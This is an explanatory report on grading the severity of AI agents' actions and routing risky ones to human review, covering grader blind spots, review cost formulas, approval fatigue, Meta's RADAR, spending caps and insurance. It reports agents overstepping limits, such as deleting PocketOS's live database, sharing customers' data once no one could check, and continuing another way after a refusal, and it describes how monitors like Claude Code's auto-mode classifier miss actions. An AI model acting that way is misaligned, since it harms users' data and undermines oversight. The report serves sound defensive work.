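2. They showed the model the full log of the same situation and asked the same question. The models recognised the risk 60–88% of the time, and 78% on average.
3. They put the model in the agent's place, just before the risky action, and let it continue. It acted safely only 5–26% of the time.

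The drop between the first two tests shows how much the presentation matters. A summary such as "deleted the files without verifying their importance" nearly states the answer, while a model reading the log has to notice that the agent skipped the check.

There are reasons to discount the exact figures. All 328 situations were risky, so a model that called everything risky would get a perfect score on the first two tests. The situations also came from runs in which agents had already done something risky, which makes the third result look worse than it would on a random sample. And the models are old, with the newest from early 2025.

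Newer models do better but still have the problem. *AURA-Eval* covers 20 models, including some of the leading ones from early 2026. The leading models acted unsafely in 5–7% of cases where there was a safe way to do what the user asked, and in 27–40% of cases where there wasn't and the agent had to refuse, ask or suggest something else. Agents whose reasoning recognised the risk generally acted more safely. But when the small model Llama 3.1 8B spelled out the likely consequences, about half of its actions were still unsafe.

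Agents may also be less cautious when no one can check an action before it takes effect. *AURA-Eval* includes 86 cases in which an agent acted safely and the researchers then removed the chance for such a check. In 45 of them (52%), the agent switched to an unsafe action. Some agents at first withheld customers' personal data from an outsider, but sent it once the user had approved the sharing in advance and become unavailable. The data was just as sensitive as before, though the user's approval arguably made sending it acceptable.

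A separate grader is therefore safer, even if it uses the same model. Tang, Li and colleagues had a second copy of the agent's model criticise each proposed action, after another step had rewritten the log as a short general description. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of safe outcomes rose from 18% to 80%. Just telling the agent to be careful raised it to 55%. These figures don't include harmless actions that the second copy would have blocked.

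### When graders share a blind spot

Adding more graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three graders each miss 10% of severe actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of severe actions will be missed by all three. If they all miss the same actions for the same reason, such as a misleading "test" label, that share rises to 10%, and their agreement makes the wrong grades look more reliable.

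A standard formula estimates how many independent graders a group is worth. If there are *k* graders and the average correlation between their errors is *r*:

effective number of graders = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten models that acted as judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 in 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 if their errors had been independent. Those models were labeling text, not grading actions, so the numbers may be different for severity tiers.

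Using a second grader from another company doesn't reliably solve this. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger correlations among the most accurate models, including models from different providers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that general language models and models built to make decisions tended to make mistakes on the same items. One possible cause it mentions is that models tend to avoid giving the top grades, which on a severity scale would mean grading the worst actions too low.

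Models can agree with one another more than people do and still not agree with people. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), models and people answered ten questions about hateful comments, and the models agreed with one another more than people did on nine of them. On whether a comment was hate speech, alpha was 0.86 among the models and 0.66 among people, but the models' answers matched the typical human answer less closely on that question than on any other.

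Owiredu-Ashley's study has the clearest example, for agent actions, of graders agreeing on a wrong grade. The three models agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.91, yet all three gave L4 to every run in which a chain of harmful actions had escalated, when the correct grade was L6. For example, when an agent sent data to an attacker and then deleted it, the models identified the sending but didn't raise the grade for the deletion. Such chains were rare, so these mistakes hardly affected the overall agreement. A majority vote would have been wrong on every one of these runs, and only the comparison with the program's grades revealed the mistakes.

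Human experts can make the same mistake as each other too, as most of the CVSS users did on two of the Scope questions. Experts' rankings of the main risks of AI applications match recorded incidents only weakly (weighted kappa 0.20), according to *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026).

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that graders share. For severity tiers, the answers to those examples should come from measurement rather than another opinion. For example, a company can run a deletion in a realistic copy of its system, count what disappears and time how long engineers take to restore it. Most of the examples should be severe, because those are the cases a grader most needs to catch. If a grader catches all of 29 independent severe examples, the company can be 95% confident that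 it misses at most 10% of similar actions.

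## Using severity tiers to decide who reviews an action

A company with a tested grader still has to decide what to do with the actions in each tier. A review takes time and doesn't catch every mistake, so it is worth doing only when the possible loss is large enough. That threshold depends on how often the agent is wrong and how often the reviewer notices.

### Five responses to a tier

| Response | What happens | Main weakness |
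|---|---|---|
| Run and log | The action runs at once, and the application keeps a record | Nobody sees a mistake until later |
| Notify, with time to cancel | The application tells a person, waits for a set time and then runs the action | If the person is away, the action runs anyway |
| Ask one person | Nothing happens until someone approves | People approve without reading |
| Require two people | Two people have to approve separately | The second may rely on the first |
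| Forbid | The agent can't take the action at all | It blocks legitimate work too |

The second response includes a delay because being told about a deletion is little use once the data has gone. The third response needs a plan for reviewers who don't answer. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to someone else or the application falls back on a safe default. The safe default is usually to do nothing, but not if the agent is asking to shut down a server that is leaking customers' data.

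AWS also suggests showing the reviewer the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the steps taken so far. The reasoning can mislead the reviewer, as it would have at PocketOS, so the review request should start with facts from a lookup, such as the number of live records on the volume.

Forbidding an action often means a person has to do it instead. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the check that screens each tool call is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside address, which Anthropic calls a "hard deny". A user who wants to send the code anyway has to leave automatic mode or run the command themselves.

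### When a review is worth its cost

Let *q* be the chance that the action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *r* the chance that the reviewer notices and *c* the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is *q* × *L*. With one, the company pays *c* and still loses *L* if the action is wrong and the reviewer misses it, so the expected cost is *c* + *q* × (1 − *r*) × *L*. The review is cheaper when:

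*q* × *L* × *r* > *c*

Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer notices 80% of mistakes, and each review costs $2. Review is then worth its cost when a wrong action would cause a loss of more than $2 / (0.001 × 0.8) = $2,500.

The $2 has to cover everything the review costs, including delays and mistaken refusals. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 1% of correct actions and each of those refusals wastes $50 of work, *c* rises by about $0.50 and the threshold rises to $3,125.

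For the imaginary retailer's four tiers, the same numbers give these results:

| Tier | Money lost if the action is wrong | Expected saving from a review | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under $100 | Under $0.08 | Run and log |
| 2 | $100 to under $10,000 | $0.08 to under $8 | Notify, or ask one person above $2,500 |
| 3 | $10,000 to under $1 million | $8 to under $800 | Ask one person |
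| 4 | $1 million or more | $800 or more | Require two people, or forbid |

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads fields from financial documents. It concludes that one confidence threshold generally won't suit every field, because errors are more serious in some fields than in others. It also notes that if reviewers are expensive or unreliable enough, review isn't worthwhile however low the software's confidence is.

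The threshold depends heavily on the reviewer's reliability. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, which would raise the threshold from $2,500 to about $14,700. After 50 or more prompts, they caught 5%, which would raise it to $40,000. If extra prompts make reviewers less attentive, each unnecessary prompt also makes them more likely to miss a dangerous command.

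Whether a person should review an action also depends on how reliable the agent is. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) describes a robot that has failed at a task and can either try a repair based on its own diagnosis or first ask a person, whose answer is right 80% of the time. If asking costs 3 units and a wrong repair costs 10, the robot should ask when its diagnosis is right less than 59% of the time. That threshold rises to 82% if asking costs 1 unit, and if asking costs 10, the robot should never ask. A company may therefore need new review thresholds after it changes its agent's model, even though the severity tiers stay the same.

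Younesi tested a system that considers both likelihood and severity, in which a small AI model hands doubtful actions to a larger model instead of a person. The small model's confidence must be higher for it to run a destructive action alone. On 52 test tasks, 3.8% of the actions that ran were both wrong and risky, compared with 15.4% when the small model handled everything and 10.8% when the system handed over actions at random. The result is encouraging but weak, because these percentages represent only two, eight and about six mistakes. On 100 longer tasks, the advantage over random handovers could have been due to chance.

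### Uncertain and ruinous losses

A grader may be unable to tell whether a database table holds test data or customers' orders. Suppose it assigns a 90% chance that a mistaken deletion would cost $1,000 and a 10% chance that it would cost $100,000. The average loss is 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100,000 = $10,900, which is above the $2,500 threshold even though the most likely loss is below it. The rule uses the average, so uncertainty about a large loss is a reason to review. A quick lookup may be better than a review if it can show what the table contains.

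The rule also assumes that the company can survive an occasional loss. Suppose the retailer's agents delete 1,000 old files a day, and each deletion has a 1 in 10 million chance of being a mistake that would cost $5 million and bankrupt the company. The expected saving from a review is $0.40, so under the rule, the company would not spend $2 on one.

But 1,000 deletions a day is 365,000 a year, which gives a 3.6% chance of bankruptcy each year and about a 52% chance over 20 years. Most owners would find that unacceptable. Reviews that caught 80% of mistakes would reduce the annual chance to about 0.7%.

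The retailer would also have trouble confirming that the chance is 1 in 10 million. It would need about 30 million deletions without a mistake to be 95% confident, which would take 82 years. For losses that could end the company, it is safer to ignore *q* and require review every time.

### Adding a second reviewer

If the first reviewer catches 80% of mistakes and the second independently catches 80% of the rest, the second review is worth its cost when the loss is above $12,500. If the second reviewer catches only 5% of what the first missed, the loss has to be above $200,000.

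The lower catch rate may be more realistic. Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dose of medicine. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on the practice, cites observations in which nurses carried out over 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse's check, and those checks didn't significantly reduce medication errors.

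Anthropic's experiment gives a similar result for a person checking after a model. The automatic mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The human testers stopped six of the 116 it allowed, or about 5%. Adding these testers to the automatic check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Requiring two approvals works better if the second reviewer sees the facts but not the first reviewer's decision. It may also help to give the reviewers different jobs. For example, one could check what a deletion would destroy while the other confirms with the data's owner that the data should be deleted.

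### A day's work for the reviewers

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 could do severe harm. The grader catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Could do severe harm | Other actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to review | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Not sent | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

At one minute each, the reviews take about 35 hours a day, full-time work for about five people. Only 4.5% of the requests warrant review, and five severe actions run without it.

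The false alarms also raise the break-even point for review. The company pays for about 22 reviews, or $44, to check one severe action. If the reviewers prevent no losses among the other 1,998 actions, the reviews save money only when a severe loss averages more than about $55,000, rather than $2,500.

Most actions that could do severe harm are correct. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the 95 severe actions sent to review each day will include a mistake about once every 11 days. In that time, the reviewers read about 22,000 requests, almost all of which they should approve.

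People are bad at looking for something that rare. In experiments described in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), people searched images for a target, and making the target rarer raised the share they missed from 10% to 30–40% or more. This was mainly because they became less willing to say they had found one, rather than less able to see it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes to the task meant to solve this, including having two people search together. Inserting periods with many targets and telling people how they had done was the only change that improved detection of rare targets, but it also caused more false alarms.

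Reading a command differs from searching an image, but a company could try something similar by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request and telling the reviewer afterwards whether they caught it. The company would also learn its reviewers' actual *r* instead of assuming 80%.

A grader with fewer false alarms would reduce the workload, though it might miss more severe actions. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's automatic check wrongly flagged 0.4% of real traffic and missed 17% of real actions that went too far. A severity grader with those rates would send about 483 of the 100,000 actions to review, which would take eight hours instead of 35, but it would miss 17 severe actions a day instead of five. With the numbers used above, the longer review list is worth the extra work only if the average severe loss exceeds about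 $335,000.

### Whether people read what they approve

People who get many approval requests stop paying attention to them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Many turn the requests off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

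Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 incidents that Zhong and colleagues collected. Approval had been automatic in 80 of those, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains, and a reviewer who sees only that line can't tell what the code does, however carefully they read it.

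Developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described similar pressures. The study warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust, so a company shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as permission to stop asking. One developer refused several requests, but the agent carried on in another way.

*Habituation at the Gate* provides longer-term evidence from 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code. They approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved during those months, which would justify both trends. But reviewers who became more approving tended to comment less, and approval of human-written code fell in the same projects.

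Reviewers can also miss problems for reasons other than being busy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the results, but didn't produce the evidence that would have revealed the hidden defects in its work. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found many more defects on some than on others, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the review worked.

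People can also approve actions nobody asked for, even when the request is clear. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40% of the time. The figure is 32% without a harmless phone call to confirm a flight, which most of them approved.

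Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which left most decisions for later, and they then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Nothing real was at stake, and some participants may have welcomed the extra help. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to this group, so the comparison isn't fully random. Still, the result suggests that people can use "ask" to put off a decision, and a company choosing responses for its tiers could easily do the same.

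Human reviewers who caught 80% of mistakes in a test would be well worth their cost for severe actions. But a company shouldn't assume its reviewers will catch 80% without measuring it.

### Approval boards and failed changes

IT departments have required stricter approval for risky changes for decades, often through the change advisory boards described earlier. *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from the software delivery research programme DORA, says the programme's 2019 research found no evidence that more formal, external approval was associated with fewer failed changes. The research also found that such approval slowed teams down. Teams then tended to release larger batches of changes less often, which made failures more likely.

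Earlier surveys had similar results. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes the book *Accelerate* (2018), which used surveys from 2014 to 2017 and found no correlation between external approval and the share of changes that failed.

These correlations could hide a real benefit. Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software and is critical of the boards, notes that some companies set them up after a series of failures. If a board brought such a company's high failure rate down to the average, a survey would find no difference. The surveys also count failures without measuring their severity, so a board that prevented only the worst ones might appear to have no effect.

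It is harder to explain away how rarely the boards in the UK regulator's sample refused a major change. In some firms, the board had not rejected a single change, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Some teams may have fixed weak proposals before the meeting because they knew the board would review them. But the regulator suggested that the boards might be acting more like air traffic control, according to Simmons & Simmons, which would mean scheduling changes rather than checking them.

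DORA recommends that a colleague on the team review each change, that automated tests catch what they can, and that high-risk changes get extra scrutiny. Its two reasons also apply to agents: people far from a change may not understand its effects, and treating all changes alike leaves too little attention for the ones that need it. A request to delete a database should therefore go to someone who knows what is in it, rather than to whoever is most senior.

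### Meta lets low-risk changes skip review

In May 2026, Adams and colleagues described RADAR, a system at Meta that lets some low-risk code changes go live without a human reviewer. Meta's engineers were each submitting 51% more changes a month than a year earlier, mostly because of AI agents, and a falling share of changes got a review within 24 hours.

For most changes written by an AI tool, the process works like this:

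1. Fixed rules exclude some code, including code covered by financial reporting law. A standard set of instructions for Meta's AI coding tool also needs a good record over the past 60 days, with no serious incidents and few reversals.
2. The Diff Risk Score, Meta's prediction of which changes will cause an incident, has to place the change among the safest 20%. For instructions with an established safety record, the limit is the safest 50%.
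3. A language model reads the code. It has to be at least 8 out of 10 confident that the change is safe, and any warning sign sends the change to a person.
4. The approved change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

Meta also gives each set of instructions a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes. The default is stricter for changes written by people, which have to be among the safest 5%.

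RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them live. Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the rate of serious incidents was one-fiftieth as high. Adams and colleagues also report that the typical time to finish a change fell by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they probably mean that changes reviewed by people took several times as long.

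RADAR gets the easiest changes, so its low incident rate doesn't show that it reviews code better than people do. In Meta's figures from 2024, the safer half of changes caused about 11% of serious faults, so their fault rate was already about an eighth of the riskier half's. RADAR's other rules select even safer changes, such as removing unused code. More relevant evidence is that experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that human review would not have caught any of them. The best test would be to send a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

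RADAR is still good evidence that a large company can stop reviewing many routine changes without an obvious rise in incidents. But engineers can usually reverse a code change. The same approach would be riskier for agents that send payments or delete data, because the delay before those actions run may be the last chance to stop them.

### Lowering the worst case instead of estimating it

Some engineers would rather make severe harm impossible than try to predict it. For example, a company can give a purchasing agent a payment card with a $500 daily limit. The agent may still buy the wrong thing, but it can't exceed the limit, even if it misunderstands its task or someone tricks it. With the earlier numbers, reviewing a $500 payment would save at most $0.40 on average, so the company can let the agent spend without asking.

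| Measure | Worst case without it | Worst case with it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | The agent spends the whole balance | The agent spends up to the cap |
| Delayed deletion | The data disappears at once | The data is unavailable until someone restores it |
| Separate backup | The data and the backup both disappear | The company loses changes since the last backup |
| Narrow permissions | The agent damages anything in the account | The agent damages one project |

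Railway, the hosting company in the PocketOS case, responded mostly in this way. Abdelwahab says the aim is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Railway now makes deletions reversible for 48 hours and delays deleting the backups. It also offers a connection for AI tools that uses short-lived credentials and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. If PocketOS's agent had been limited to the staging environment, its wrong guess could not have destroyed the live database.

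A big advantage of these measures is that they don't depend on a grader detecting a problem. Engineers can set them up and test them without time pressure. They also reduce the number of permission requests. Anthropic found that running Claude Code in a sandbox, and automatically approving actions within it, cut permission prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). That paper adds that the protection works only if the sandbox is set up correctly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs its own configuration.

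### What an insurer's policy limit can and can't do

Insurers also use caps, called policy limits, which set the most they have to pay. An insurer may underestimate the maximum loss for a building, but if the policy limit is $10 million, it will pay no more than that for the building. Buchanan and colleagues note that for business interruption, the limit is the only figure an insurer can know before a loss, because nobody can predict how long a particular closure will last.

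An insurance policy limit caps the insurer's payment without reducing the loss. If a $15 million building with a $10 million policy burns down, the owner bears the other $5 million. A spending cap on an agent, by contrast, prevents the excess loss. A cap on the damages a software supplier must pay is more like the policy limit, since the customer still bears the rest of the harm.

What an insurance limit or a spending cap covers depends on its wording. Buchanan and colleagues point out that the limit on a policy covering several buildings might mean the value of the largest building or of all of them together. Similarly, a $500 spending cap might apply to each payment, each agent or the whole company. Like the running totals discussed earlier, the cap limits the company's total loss only if it covers all the agents and a long enough period.

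A limit alone also isn't enough to estimate the expected loss. Two agents with the same $500 limit may lose very different amounts in a year if one makes mistakes ten times as often.

### Where caps don't help

Caps work best for things a system can count and stop, such as dollars or deleted records, and less well for information. An agent that answers customers' emails has to be able to read personal data and send messages. Limiting it to 100 emails a day would limit how many people it could harm, but a single email to the wrong person could still do serious harm, for example by revealing a customer's medical condition.

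Some small actions have large effects. Changing one web address costs nothing but can take a shop offline. Buying a $30 chemical could break the law. A spending cap low enough to prevent serious harm may also stop the agent from doing its job, such as paying a supplier the $80,000 a company owes.

Each measure protects only against the kind of damage its designers had in mind. In *Accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's forum, a customer who had wiped a live database with a command run inside it asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. A reply explained that PocketOS's case was very different because its agent had deleted the whole storage volume, which Railway's safeguards covered. A 48-hour delay on deleting a volume doesn't protect against a command that deletes the data but leaves the volume in place.

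It therefore makes sense to set caps first and then grade what an agent can still do within them. The company also has to control who can change a cap, because a spending limit offers no protection if the agent can raise it. A request to raise the limit should get the tier that matches the largest loss the new limit would allow.

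## Checking the grades against incidents and losses

A company can only find out whether its grades are accurate by comparing them with what happened afterwards. Insurers can use claims, and IT departments can use incident records. Several organisations have collected incidents involving AI, but the public collections don't seem to include grades assigned before the actions ran, so a company that wants to check its grader will have to keep its own records.

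### Incidents graded after the harm

Bahidika applied the four-tier scheme described earlier to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. In April 2026 it held 1,449 incidents, going back to 1983. Of the 214 that annotators had classified in enough detail, 177 had labels for both the level of harm and the system's autonomy.

| Tier | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| T1: automatic | 121 | 68% |
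| T2: notify | 9 | 5% |
| T3: approve | 6 | 3% |
| T4: forbid | 41 | 23% |

The 23% is not an estimate of the share of agent actions that belong in the top tier. Bahidika's rule put an incident in T4 if it had caused tangible harm and in T1 if it had caused none, so the tier mostly restates the outcome, which someone grading a tool call in advance doesn't know. Many of the incidents may not involve agents calling tools, since 98 of the 177 were in the lowest autonomy category.

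The share in T4 also depends on the labels. In a separate analysis, Bahidika puts the 15 harmful events with low autonomy in T2 instead, which would reduce T4 to 26 incidents, or 15%. In an older set of 72 incidents with different labels, 7% were in T4.

Three annotators independently labeled some of the same incidents. The kappas for the resulting tiers were 0.58 for one pair of annotators (72 incidents), 0.77 for another (53) and 0.75 for the third (only eight). This is fairly good agreement, but the annotators were describing harm that had already happened, which is easier than predicting it.

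Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* is closer to the subject. Cyera, which sells data security software, started with more than 7,200 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from sources such as news stories, incident databases and developers' forums. It verified 344 cases in which AI systems had harmed an organisation, 188 of them with no outside attacker.

The count comes from Cyera, a vendor that benefits if agents look dangerous. The bigger problem is that nobody knows how many actions the 188 cases came from, so the count can't give a rate. Surveys have a similar gap. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm EMA, but the headline figure doesn't separate agents that opened the wrong file from agents that deleted a database.

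### How risky ordinary actions are

Anthropic's study of nearly a million tool calls covers ordinary actions as well as disasters, and 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible. Claude also rated each call's risk on a scale closer to severity than to likelihood, from 1 (no consequences if something went wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm).

Anthropic grouped similar calls and published some of the average ratings. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 4.8, retrieving patients' medical records 4.4, and trading cryptocurrency autonomously 2.2. The trading figure seems low, since a bad trade can lose a lot of money, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. It also suspects that many of the riskiest calls came from safety tests.

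An average can hide the calls that matter most. If Claude rated 990 of 1,000 calls at 1 and the other ten at 10, the average would be 1.09.

Anthropic checked the ratings against internal data where it could, but it couldn't read the customers' calls because of privacy rules. In a manual check, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes labeled calls as having involvement when they had none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits, including its finding that a person was involved in some way in 73% of calls. Claude had no fixed criteria for each risk level, so the ratings are better for comparing actions than for judging any one of them. Anthropic also couldn't link separate calls into a full session, and it didn't compare the ratings with later losses.

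The study is good evidence that a model rates most calls as harmless, but it can't show how often the model is wrong about the rest.

### How insurers treat agents in 2026

Insurers have a financial reason to learn what AI agents' mistakes cost, but so far they have published more about what they will cover than about the claims they have paid.

Some insurers are excluding AI from existing policies. Phillips (2026) reports in *Viewpoint* that more than 60 US insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, though not all have put them into effect. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three standard exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in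 Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

Cyber insurers seem more willing to keep covering AI. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that they are mostly clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions. But cyber policies are usually written to cover security events, such as break-ins. An agent may cause a large loss without a security event, for example by deleting a database using access its owner gave it.

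Much of the insurance cover is therefore uncertain. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) reports an estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may be in conventional policies that weren't designed to cover agents. AIUC sells specialist cover, so it has a commercial interest in a high estimate.

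Some policies specifically cover AI risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists limits of $25 million from the insurer Armilla and $50 million from AIUC. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* gives a range of $2 million to $50 million, with annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars. Leung and colleagues relied on insurers' public statements, so their list doesn't show which claims insurers would pay.

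Insurers don't seem to have published how they choose these limits. AIUC bases its approach on safeguards that auditors can check, according to Fortune (2025). Klaimee, another company that insures agents, scans public data about the agent, asks 30 questions about how its owner manages it, and tests its behaviour. Klaimee uses the results to set a risk score and a price. Such checks may help predict how often an agent will fail.

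There are almost no public claims data. Claims Journal reports that insurers have relatively little history of AI-driven losses to use in setting prices. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* mentions that the insurer Coalition analyzed nearly 200 cyber claims and named chatbots as an emerging risk. That analysis isn't a record of losses from agents and has no advance estimates to compare with the claims.

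The records behind a claim may be poor as well. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li discusses an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta, and writes that it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the AIUC report behind the 90% estimate, calls for the industry to collect incident data. One example it draws on is the Closed Claims Project, in which anaesthetists study settled malpractice claims to learn how patients were harmed.

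### What to record before and after an action

A company doesn't need to wait for the insurers. It can check its own grades like this:

1. Before an action runs, the application saves the tier, the estimated loss, the facts behind the estimate and the safeguards it relies on. It also saves which grader assigned the tier, including the version of any model or rule. Nobody can edit this record later.
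2. If a reviewer sees the action, the application saves the decision and the reason for it.
3. Afterwards, someone who hasn't seen the tier records whether the action went wrong and what it cost, using the same kinds of harm as the severity scale. They update the loss after, say, 90 days.
4. The company counts the actions that went wrong in each tier, and how many of them caused a loss above the tier's upper limit. It does the same for each grader.
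5. Someone investigates the largest exceedances to find out which fact or assumption was wrong.

The delay in the third step matters because the first figure may be much too high or much too low. At PocketOS, for example, the data seemed lost for more than a day before Railway recovered it.

The application should also give each tool call a reference number that staff can quote in incident reports. Otherwise the company may struggle to link incidents to tool calls, as Rabobank did when it could link under 2% of its incidents to a change.

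The top tier needs the dollar estimate because it has no upper limit. On the imaginary retailer's scale, a $50 million loss is still within tier 4, even if the estimate was only $5 million.

### Scoring the graders

McGuinness wanted insurers to score their underwriters because neither the underwriters nor their managers could otherwise tell good estimates from poor ones. He suggested tracking each underwriter's average error, giving more weight to errors on large risks, and comparing underwriters who handle similar work.

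That last suggestion is useful for agents because a rule that grades only small refunds will probably have a better record than a model that grades all the unclear cases, even if the model is the better grader.

But the average error can make a grader look cautious even when some losses far exceed its estimates, as in the earlier example of 100 fires. It also rewards the wrong estimate, because a grader can reduce the average error to zero by predicting the average loss instead of the maximum.

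The exceedance rate is a better measure because it shows how often the loss was larger than the grader's worst-case estimate. It works best with a target, such as 5% for estimates at McGuinness's 95% level.

But a grader can avoid exceedances by putting everything in tier 4, so the company should also track how many actions each grader sends to review.

### Ten past actions

Suppose the retailer looks back at ten actions. Fixed rules graded five of them, and a model graded the other five.

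| Action | Grader | Tier | Estimate | What happened | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reformat a product list | Rules | 1 | $20 | Correct | $0 |
| 2. Refund $400 | Rules | 2 | $400 | Wrong customer | $400 |
| 3. Email 50 delivery dates | Rules | 1 | $90 | Wrong dates | $40 |
| 4. Delete a "test" table | Model | 1 | $50 | It held live orders, which engineers restored | $6,000 |
| 5. Discount a kettle | Rules | 2 | $2,000 | 90% off instead of 10% | $14,000 |
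| 6. Pay a supplier $80,000 | Model | 3 | $80,000 | Wrong account, but the bank returned the money | $300 |
| 7. Delete 40,000 accounts | Model | 4 | $5 million | A reviewer stopped it | Not known |
| 8. Email a file on 300 customers | Model | 3 | $30,000 | A reviewer stopped it | Not known |
| 9. Delete old log files | Rules | 1 | $50 | Correct | $0 |
| 10. Change the shop's web address | Model | 2 | $5,000 | Correct | $0 |

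Five actions ran and went wrong. Two of them, the deleted table and the discounted kettle, caused losses above their tier's limit.

| Group | Ran and went wrong | Exceedances |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Tier 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Tier 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Tier 4 | 0 | No evidence |
| Rules | 3 | 1 |
| Model | 2 | 1 |

The three correct actions don't count because severity is the harm an action would cause if it went wrong. Including those actions would make the estimates look better without testing them.

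The exceedance rate is two in five, or 40%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%, and the retailer can't tell which grader is better. But if its target was 5%, grades that met the target would produce two or more exceedances in five cases only about 2.3% of the time, so the retailer has good reason to doubt them.

The average error, by contrast, makes the graders look too cautious. The five errors are $0, −$50, +$5,950, +$12,000 and −$79,700, which average −$12,360. The average is negative only because the bank returned the supplier's payment.

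The two exceedances need different remedies. The model relied on the table's name, so checking the table's contents would have helped. The rules were based on the assumption that staff would correct a wrong price within a few hours, but the wrong price stayed up all weekend. The retailer could raise the estimate or block discounts above 50%.

### Learning without waiting for losses

A careful company may have very few losses, and it would need 299, all within their estimates, to show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of losses exceed their estimates. It can learn faster from events that caused little or no damage.

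A near miss is an action that could easily have caused a serious loss but didn't. The $80,000 payment is one, because the bank recovered the money but might not have been able to a day later. Some public records already separate actual from potential harm. The OECD's incident monitor, which uses labels written by AI, classes *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) as an incident because harm occurred. A report that only warned of possible harm would be classed as a hazard.

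For each near miss, someone who hasn't seen the grade can estimate what the loss would have been. The estimate is an opinion, so the company shouldn't add it to the measured losses. But comparing these estimates with the grades may show that a grader keeps overlooking the same thing.

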